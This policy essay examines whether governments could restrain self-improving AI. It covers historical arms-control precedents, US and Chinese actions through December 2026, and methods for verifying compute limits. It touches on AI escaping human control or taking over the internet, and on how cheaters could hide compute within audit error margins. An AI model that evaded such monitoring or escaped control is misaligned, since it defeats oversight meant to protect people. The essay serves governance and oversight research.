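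### The cases side by side

| Case | What people feared | Usefulness to a rival | Could others see cheating? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | A German bomb | Decisive | No | America raced, though Germany had given up |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A nuclear arms race | Decisive | Only with intrusive inspections | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Mass killing, and a Soviet lead | Very high | Tests probably, research no | Both countries built it |
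| Nuclear testing, from 1963 | Fallout and an arms race | High | Yes, except underground | Tests moved underground and later became rare |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, from 1970 | Nuclear war among many states | High | Mostly, with inspections | Nine nuclear powers |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Deliberate epidemics | Low for a nuclear power | No | America stopped, the Soviet Union cheated |
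| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Escaped microbes | Unclear at the time | Partly | A short pause, then safety rules |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | Harm to children, loss of dignity | Low | Partly | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable genome editing, from 2018 | Harm to children and descendants | Low for decades | Partly | Three births, then prison and a stricter law |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals, from 1987 | Skin cancer and damage to nature | Moderate, with substitutes | Yes, from air samples | An almost complete phase-out |

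Fear has clearly stopped some technologies, or stopped most people from using them. But in no case in the table did rivals jointly give up a technology that each considered decisive. Restraint was strongest where the technology was of little use to a rival or had a good substitute. It also helped if cheating was easy to detect. The clearest example is nuclear testing, where the banned tests were the ones each side could detect.

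### How common is restraint?

Ten well-known cases can't show how often fear stops a technology, so researchers have looked for more. The research group AI Impacts collects "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated and eleven more that look plausible, including CFCs and human genetic engineering. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, has compiled an unfinished list of candidate cases, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case carries over to AI.

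The three cases investigated are geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Safety rules and public opposition made nuclear plants in America about ten times as expensive to build. They also reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. Challenge trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier, but the first one took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

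It is less clear that anyone was strongly tempted to cool the planet. A cooler planet benefits everyone, but a company that paid for it couldn't charge everyone for the benefit. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because the value that any one actor could capture might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies expect to capture much more of the value they create.

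Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people greatly overestimate how strong economic forces are. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten fields where caution or ethics appears to have slowed valuable work. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Her most relevant point for Vinge's argument is that quite different countries often became cautious about the same things without any treaty. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, for example, even though it might make a country more competitive.

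Grace also argues that a machine likely to destroy its makers is useless to them, so they don't need a treaty to avoid building it. This is correct if they believe the machine is likely to destroy them. But the hydrogen bomb's designers expected to survive their invention, and the people now building more capable AI expect the same.

Fear is rarely the whole reason a technology was abandoned in the cases Maas describes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. America, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima was never built. But other projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or a change of fashion. English inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for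 centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas finds that genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was behind only a few of the decisions.

These lists have selection problems that work in opposite directions. Restraint is probably more common than it looks, because abandoned technologies leave few traces. The hydrogen bomb is famous, but a weapon that a committee rejected may survive only as a footnote, and historians may wrongly assume that it would never have worked. But AI Impacts chose promising examples to investigate, and Maas was looking for restraint. Neither list includes all the technologies that people feared and built anyway, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds.

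The CNAS report gets closer, because its table covers failed attempts at arms control as well as successful ones. Of the 44 entries, 29 are rated at least partly successful and were still working when the report was published in 2022. Six failed outright, three were short-lived, three collapsed after the Cold War, and three are ancient rules with unknown results. Even this count overstates how often fear restrains a technology, because several successes concern things that few armies wanted, such as weapons on the moon, and the table omits weapons that nobody tried to restrict. The Biological Weapons Convention is rated "generally successful, with some exceptions", although the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. One verdict is also out of date, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has expired.

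### What makes restraint likely

The military analysts Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. States have renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful. A horrible weapon is therefore fairly easy to ban only if it isn't very valuable.

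Even when states want an agreement, it has to be practical. Lamberth and Scharre find that restraint is more likely under these conditions:

- The rule is simple. Armies have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.
- States can avoid breaking it by accident. Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and Britain retaliated.
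- Each side can check on the other.
- Only a few countries have to agree.

The legal form matters much less than the fear that a rival will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and restraint by one side alone was rare.

History's most successful weapons ban was Japan's ban on guns, which Dafoe cites. The government that unified the country in 1603 took control of gun-making and then ordered almost no guns, as the CNAS report describes. With no serious competitor at home or abroad, it kept the ban for about 250 years. The popes who banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139 did not control Europe's competing rulers, and the weapon was in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century.

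States sometimes find it easier to ban a weapon before their armies depend on it. They banned blinding lasers this way in 1995, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that ban as a precedent for preventing a dangerous technology. The ban is a weak precedent for AI because armies had little need to blind people permanently. It also applies only to lasers designed for that purpose, so laser research continued freely.

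### How far self-improving AI fits

Restraint is most closely associated with technologies that have little value to a rival, which is not true of AI. As Shulman and Armstrong argued, AI brings large benefits long before it becomes dangerous. Maas notes that developers have often abandoned technologies that required long, uncertain work with nothing profitable to sell along the way. But AI companies earn money from each new model.

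The closest economic comparison may be the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that societies have almost never had to regulate a technology that could raise output tenfold. England banned exports of its new machinery and barred skilled workers from emigrating, but largely failed to keep the technology to itself. Because England was protecting an advantage, every other country had good reason to help smugglers. A country that feared self-improving AI would have less reason to undermine a ban on it.

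AI development is only partly visible to outsiders. Daley places it between missile silos, which satellites can easily count, and biotechnology, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary industry. Outsiders can see the buildings, power and cooling that a large cluster of AI chips needs, but the same cluster can serve customers, run permitted research or train a banned model. AI Impacts similarly argues that an unauthorised nuclear reactor becomes obvious early in its construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine.

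Other features of AI are more favourable to an agreement. Only a few countries can currently develop the most capable systems, which makes agreement easier. A self-improving system that escaped control could also ruin its owner, which gives the owner a stronger selfish reason to hold back than producers of ozone-destroying chemicals had. Each of those producers kept the profit from its own sales, while everyone shared the damage. Countries might also accept a substitute, such as AI systems that do useful work but don't take over AI research, although today's general-purpose models do both.

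An agreement on AI may also have to work much better than past agreements have. AI Impacts observes that the harm from most earlier technologies grew with the number of units, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a success rate like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's would not be enough. Governments also could not count on having time to learn from a visible failure, as they did after the ozone hole was discovered.

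Overall, AI resembles nuclear weapons in 1946 more than it resembles CFCs or cloning. History therefore supports Vinge's expectation of a race fairly well. It gives much weaker support to his claim that a race is inevitable, because no rivals in these cases faced a technology that was both decisive and likely to ruin whoever won the race for it.

### Does a delay of decades count?

Vinge's inevitability claim has no deadline, so by its standard even Japan's 250-year ban on firearms failed, and every successful ban in the table could still fail. No amount of restraint could disprove the claim, so it doesn't help governments decide whether to try restraint.

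However, Vinge also claimed that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government was in deadly fear of it. This claim can be tested within a lifetime. If frightened governments stopped the development of more capable AI for thirty years, it would be false, whatever happened afterwards. A pause of a few months, like the one on recombinant DNA research, would not refute it. Neither would an agreement that moved the work out of sight, as the partial test ban moved nuclear tests underground.

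Grace criticises people who treat a temporary delay as worthless. Her criticism is reasonable, and treaties don't normally promise to last forever or set an end point. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined agreements on nuclear weapons, naval forces, biological weapons, climate and ozone, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover how a single country can leave. Some of these agreements have lasted half a century because governments have continued to prefer them to the alternative.

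It is much less certain that they could do the same with AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* found no compelling reason to be confident that regulation could hold back AI's economic effects for several decades. The cases here don't provide one either, because the restraints that lasted that long applied to technologies that were less valuable, easier to replace or already held by the countries enforcing the rules.

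## What have governments done as they became aware?

Vinge's claim is about governments that understand the danger and fear it. Most major governments have begun to understand it since 2023, which makes their record a partial test of the claim. Officials can easily express alarm, so the best evidence is what they did when acting on it meant giving something up.

### From Bletchley to "winning the race"

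In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government, as the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports in *Трамп отверг замедление развития ИИ из-за угрозы уничтожения человечества*. Two days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish limits on the risks they would accept.

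Governments had recognised the danger and arranged to learn more about it, but none of these steps restricted what anyone could build, and development continued as fast as before.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told federal agencies to plan for lasting American dominance in AI, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). At the next summit, in Paris that February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration, and Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published *Winning the Race*, a plan to speed up innovation and reduce federal oversight.

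The repeal shows that an election can undo a government's response within days, even if the officials who wrote it are as worried as ever. Vinge, by contrast, wrote as though governments would only become more aware with time.

### Laws that require reports

American states and the European Union went further than the US federal government. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires outside audits, as thezvi notes in *AI #170*.

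Some in the federal government have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws for years, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models. But Europe is also trying to catch up in AI. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, cites a €20 billion European fund for giant AI computing centres.

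These laws influence how companies develop AI, because a company that has to publish a safety plan has a reason to write a better one, but they probably slow development very little. They also miss much of what matters for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover AI systems that companies use internally for research or don't specify which measurements to report. A company could therefore follow all the rules while its research accelerated without the public knowing.

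### Washington's export-control ban

In the spring of 2026, the White House prepared a new executive order on AI, then shelved it after David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, and others intervened. The order Trump signed in June lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

That same month, the government banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks. Garekar explains that officials had to use export-control law because the United States has no law specifically on AI safety.

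This is the clearest case so far of a major government restricting advanced AI at home out of fear. It shows that Washington can act within days against a danger it considers immediate. But the ban applied to finished models, and Anthropic could continue its research. And the government feared that hackers would misuse the models, which is a much more familiar danger than machines escaping human control.

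### September 2026

Meanwhile, people inside the AI companies were becoming more alarmed. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 of them signed a letter to the government in July. They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the text reprinted by Clark. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

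On September 8, the news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers thought uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The next day Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and had worked at OpenAI, resigned, saying the companies were gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said no laboratory had solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims well enough to keep scaling up at full speed.

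Amodei warned in an essay on September 12 that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called on companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. Because one company's restraint would not be enough, he also wanted common safety standards among democracies and negotiations with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed.

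Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". On September 14 he called the concerns a hoax. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president.

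Trump argued that slowing down would hand the lead to China, which is Vinge's competitive premise almost word for word. But he also denied that the danger was real, whereas Vinge imagined a leader who feared it. A president who thinks the risk is imaginary has no reason to slow down even without a rival, so Trump's refusal is weak evidence of what a president who believed Amodei would do.

Sacks objected on different grounds, accusing Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newcomers. He told the companies that they could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post quoted by the Associated Press, he argued that if they did not want superintelligence to exist, the simplest solution was to promise each other not to make it. He was right that the companies set the pace. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, which is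 why Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver. And a company that stops alone still faces Vinge's "someone else", in this case a rival company.

### Congress

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted "some guardrails" but said the country must not lose its lead over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted to slow the pace of development. Neither proposed concrete measures.

The boldest proposal came later that month from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent systems, create a new cabinet-level agency, and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The pause would cover work on self-improving AI if that work counted as advanced development. The bill would severely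 restrict domestic AI development, but it has not become law.

Rivalry with China is only part of the reason Congress has done so little. Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, predicted that another federal bill, GAAIA, would probably not pass. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition because they didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. If Hashim was right, competition between parties can be enough to block a bill, even without the competition between countries that Vinge expected to prevent restraint.

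### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump ruled out new AI guardrails before Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington in late September. *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same.

The summit produced two modest agreements, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). The governments would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

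As Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said a leader doesn't open its work to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of the danger with Xi's earlier statement that AI must develop under human control.

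An incident channel would let one government warn the other that an AI system had escaped or that a cyberattack was an accident. This could prevent a war but would not slow either country's research. By mid-November it was still unclear whether the channel was working, as VOA notes in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump's language changed during the autumn. On September 29, he and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits. In mid-October, he accepted that somebody needed to watch over AI's development, according to Коммерсантъ's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in control, according to The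 Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both concern how armed forces use AI, so a country could honour them while building ever more capable systems.

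At the same summit, Trump told other leaders that "we have to be careful" with superintelligence, but that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A day later, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't explain what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

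Trump could have meant anything from a hotline to a limit on training. His speech at a chip factory in Arizona on December 4 suggests his priorities had not changed. He said that superintelligence (SI) "might be too super" sometimes and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", but that "whoever wins SI wins" (RealClearPolitics, *Trump Warns*, 2026). In three months he had gone from denying the danger to mentioning it regularly, but he had not given up the race. He and Xi expect to meet again in Miami later in December.

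### How large a lead is enough?

A bigger American lead may not bring about a slowdown, because Trump cited a lead of at least a year as a reason *not* to slow down. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they should first widen their lead, for example by restricting chip exports.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that when she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones over the past year, she writes, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or might win. They point to China's strengths in other areas, many of which matter little to the most advanced AI. She concludes that without a clear answer, "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against slowing down.

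Her conversations on one trip may not represent what officials generally think, and a lead of months really could vanish during a long pause. But she identifies a weakness in any policy of winning first and being careful later. Unless a government decides in advance how large a lead is enough, it can always postpone being careful, however large its lead becomes.

Restricting chip exports also makes agreement harder, and the US still plans to keep its most advanced chips from China. An expert cited by Kommersant expects any agreement between the two countries to be soft and difficult to enforce, because Americans may see limits as a threat to their lead, while the Chinese may see them as a way to preserve it. The Soviet Union likewise complained that the Baruch Plan would preserve the American lead in nuclear weapons.

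### China's warnings and ambitions

The strongest official Chinese warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals people don't expect and even threaten human survival. It adds that these risks cross borders quickly and that no single country can handle them.

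According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

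Qing Yuan wants governments to set red lines and keep AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment, but does not ask anyone to slow down. Under this proposal, each state would choose its own way of regulating AI. Because rivals distrust one another, they would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. That may be sensible diplomacy, but agreements on these subjects would do nothing to restrain self-improving AI, and Qing Yuan also complains that international negotiations often take years while the technology changes constantly.

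Two months earlier, the state-owned *Global Times* had reported the three Anthropic researchers' fears to Chinese readers, in an article translated by Cowhig (2026). So ignorance probably doesn't explain China's policy.

On November 3, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Depending on how they are written, the standards could delay the release of models that fail a test, but the announcement doesn't commit China to slower research.

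China also shows signs of continued support for development. Zhou writes that China gives development and governance equal priority, and that Chinese companies release the full weights of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. In July, Xi urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI. Releasing models openly spreads the benefits widely, but it makes later restrictions harder to enforce because nobody can recall a model that thousands of organisations have copied.

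Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not lead to limits that hold AI back. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their designed limits or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. That exception could matter, since those are the systems that people worried about an intelligence explosion most want to restrict. Chinese companies talk openly about building AI that improves itself. The developer Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

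China's leaders have expressed more concern about loss of control than Trump has, and have been more willing to discuss it with other countries. The two governments' actions are much more alike than their statements. Both want humans to stay in control, and both support companies that are trying to automate AI research.

### The cryptography request

Officials had a narrower fear in early December, after AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. According to Digg, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the American government, had asked the two companies to pause this research and wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

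The companies announced no pause. In their joint statement of December 5, they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the NSA and two other federal bodies also issued a public statement about the advances, and that the government joined eight large technology companies in urging a rapid move to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

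Officials reacted quickly in this case for reasons that don't apply to superintelligence. The danger was specific, the agency understood the subject better than almost anyone, and only two companies had to cooperate. The government also gave up little by asking them to stop, but it would give up a great deal by stopping AI development.

Even so, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) raised Vinge's objection in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, arguing against slowing research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strong in this case because defenders need to know about a weakness before attackers find it. It is less convincing for self-improving AI, where the research itself might create the danger. The physicists who withheld nuclear findings in 1939 and 1940 faced a similar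 choice, and they too hoped mainly to gain time.

### Has public concern moved policy?

Most Americans want more caution than their government has shown. *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the results of an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between September 24 and 28. In the poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten considered human control of AI an important priority for government. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 31 percent approved.

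A legislator can't learn from these answers which rules people would accept. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of lost jobs or rising electricity bills, and not care about superintelligence. Public concern has been most visible in opposition to data centres, which is mostly about noise, water, farmland and power.

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027. Sanders has called on the new Democratic majority to pause advanced AI development, ban superintelligence and stop the construction of data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, argued that a pause "can't wait until 2027". thezvi's *AI #196* notes late-November calls for action from senators. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told VOA that Congress could complicate Trump's China policy through hearings and investigations, but that his preferences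 would still matter greatly.

On December 3, Trump signed a bipartisan law that he says will cut approval times for large power plants and pipelines from more than ten years to months. The law will probably speed up AI, because electricity is one of the main limits on new data centres. It was the first major result that Trump credited partly to the elections. He also told communities to make data centres pay but not to shut them out, and said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad.

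Public concern may have contributed to the voluntary standards in September and the talk of guardrails in November. But Trump was also responding to company leaders, members of his own party and a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. We can't tell from the sequence of events which mattered most. If public opinion had an effect, it changed what the president said and what companies volunteered to do, but it has not yet changed federal law.

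### The four levels

The table places each act at the highest level of response it reached. A rule counts as a restriction only if it slows or stops something, so a reporting requirement does not count.

| Act | Level of response | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–25 | Recognition | Steered it slightly |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Recognition, shared with rivals | Almost none |
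| American plan to win the race, 2025 | Fear of a rival, not of AI | Sped it up |
| State and European reporting laws, from 2024 | Recognition | Steered it |
| Ban on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Brief restriction at home | Delayed use, not research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Proposed restriction at home | None, since it is not law |
| Voluntary American standards, September 2026 | Recognition | Steered it slightly |
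| American–Chinese incident channel, September 2026 | Recognition, shared with rivals | None so far |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Recognition, perhaps fear | None so far |
| China's planned legislation, November 2026 | Recognition | Would steer it |
| Human control of military decisions, November 2026 | Joint restriction on use | Might steer it |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Promise without terms | None so far |
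| NSA request, December 2026 | Fear, and a request for restraint at home | Unclear |
| American permitting law, December 2026 | None | Will probably speed it up |

American limits on chip sales to China don't fit any of the four levels, because they slow only China's AI development and the US government is trying to stay ahead in its own.

The table seems to support Vinge. Three years of warnings from scientists, company leaders and finally a Communist Party journal have not led any major government to restrict the development of more capable AI, at home or jointly. The competitive argument has also been very persuasive, since Trump and Johnson both used it within a day of Amodei's essay.

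But Vinge's claim is about governments in deadly fear, and none of these governments has behaved as if it were in deadly fear of AI itself. They may be unable to stop because competition is too strong, as Vinge thought, or they may not have tried because they aren't frightened enough. The record fits both explanations equally well. Only the case of a government that was plainly frightened and had offered its rivals a serious agreement would help us tell which is right. The United States and China have not yet reached that point, so joint restraint, where Vinge's argument is weakest, remains untested. Three years is also a short trial. The Cuban missile crisis, which preceded the first test-ban treaty, came thirteen years after the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb.

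### What governments could do without being terrified

Chan and colleagues propose measures that depend more on governments recognizing an intelligence explosion than on fearing one. They argue that it would move faster than ordinary lawmaking, so governments must prepare their responses beforehand and activate them when the evidence arrives. Some of the people calling for supervision, including co-authors Pachocki and Clark, work at the companies that governments would supervise.

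They want better information first. Companies would report, in a standard form, how much of their AI research is done by AI and how quickly their algorithms are improving. Companies would also disclose how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would help economists estimate *r*. They would tell the government about incidents involving internal systems and their procedures for deciding when to give those systems more responsibility. Independent evaluators might test an AI system before a company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

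Information alone would not slow an explosion, so Chan and colleagues also consider ways to constrain one. A government could allow further development only if safety measures are adequate, or limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period. It could arrange with data-centre operators to pause particular research workloads in an emergency, and require companies to test some systems on networks cut off from the internet. The danger is that a government might use these powers to hold back every company except one it favoured.

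The remaining proposals concern adaptation. Governments would write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control, and pay for better medical defences against AI-designed diseases. They would also protect the checks on their own power before AI made them easier to evade. Some of this has begun. The United States now has a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, which could make it harder to build a dangerous virus.

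Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information with each other about incidents, as the American–Chinese channel is supposed to do, and simulate an intelligence explosion in war games. They also want governments to fund methods for verifying limits on AI before anyone has agreed to any. These methods take time to develop, and two governments that became frightened next year would need them almost immediately.

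## What would a halt require, and could it be enforced?

If frightened governments agreed to a halt, they would have to find the world's AI hardware, check what it was doing and deal with anyone who cheated. They would also have to slow research, because better algorithms would let cheaters build the banned systems with less hardware.

### Why governments would start with chips

AI developers need researchers, data, algorithms and chips. Algorithms and data can cross a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects that come from very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. A government with power over either company can influence who gets new AI chips.

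Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Regulators measure a training run by its total number of calculations, or operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Nvidia's H100, a common chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, about 32,500 H100s would need three months to do 10^26 operations. With cooling, they would use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Daley suggests that an agreement could require the owners of such large sites to hand over records of how they used the chips.

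A training run of 10^24 operations needs only about 325 H100 chips for three months. The chips would fit in one large room and cost $10 million to $13 million. Restricting compute is therefore a good way to control the largest projects but a much weaker way to control small ones.

### Checking what the chips do

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One is built into the chips, two use separate devices in the data centre, and three rely on people. The table covers the main methods and simple inspection.

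| Method | How it would work | Available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit sites, count chips and check records | Yes, if governments grant access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report banned work or answer inspectors' questions | Yes, though AI programmes would need setting up |
| Intelligence gathering | States use satellites, power data and spies to look for undeclared sites | Yes |
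| Chip security features | The chip produces a certificate of what it ran | Only in early forms |
| Network taps | A device records traffic between chips, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to see whether it matches the owner's account | The parts exist, but a system that rivals would trust does not |
| Power and other physical sensors | Sensors show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The same |

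*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) finds that physical inspections could start immediately. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. Developing the means to verify rules on AI work in data centres would take a few years of serious effort. In one scheme, states would install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the monitoring data without revealing either side's secrets.

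If two governments became frightened tomorrow and wanted a halt, they would have to start with inspectors. Daley warns that each extra check can expose valuable information, but measures that protect secrets leave more doubt about whether the other side is cheating. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more checks.

A small margin of error could also hide a lot of compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish how they divide their compute and that auditors check the figures. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough for a rule about how much compute a company uses to improve its models. But if a company had a million H100s, 6 percent would be 60,000, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in seven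 weeks.

### A draft treaty that stops AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets these limits on training:

- Runs above 10^24 operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
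- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is limited to 10^23 operations.

Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

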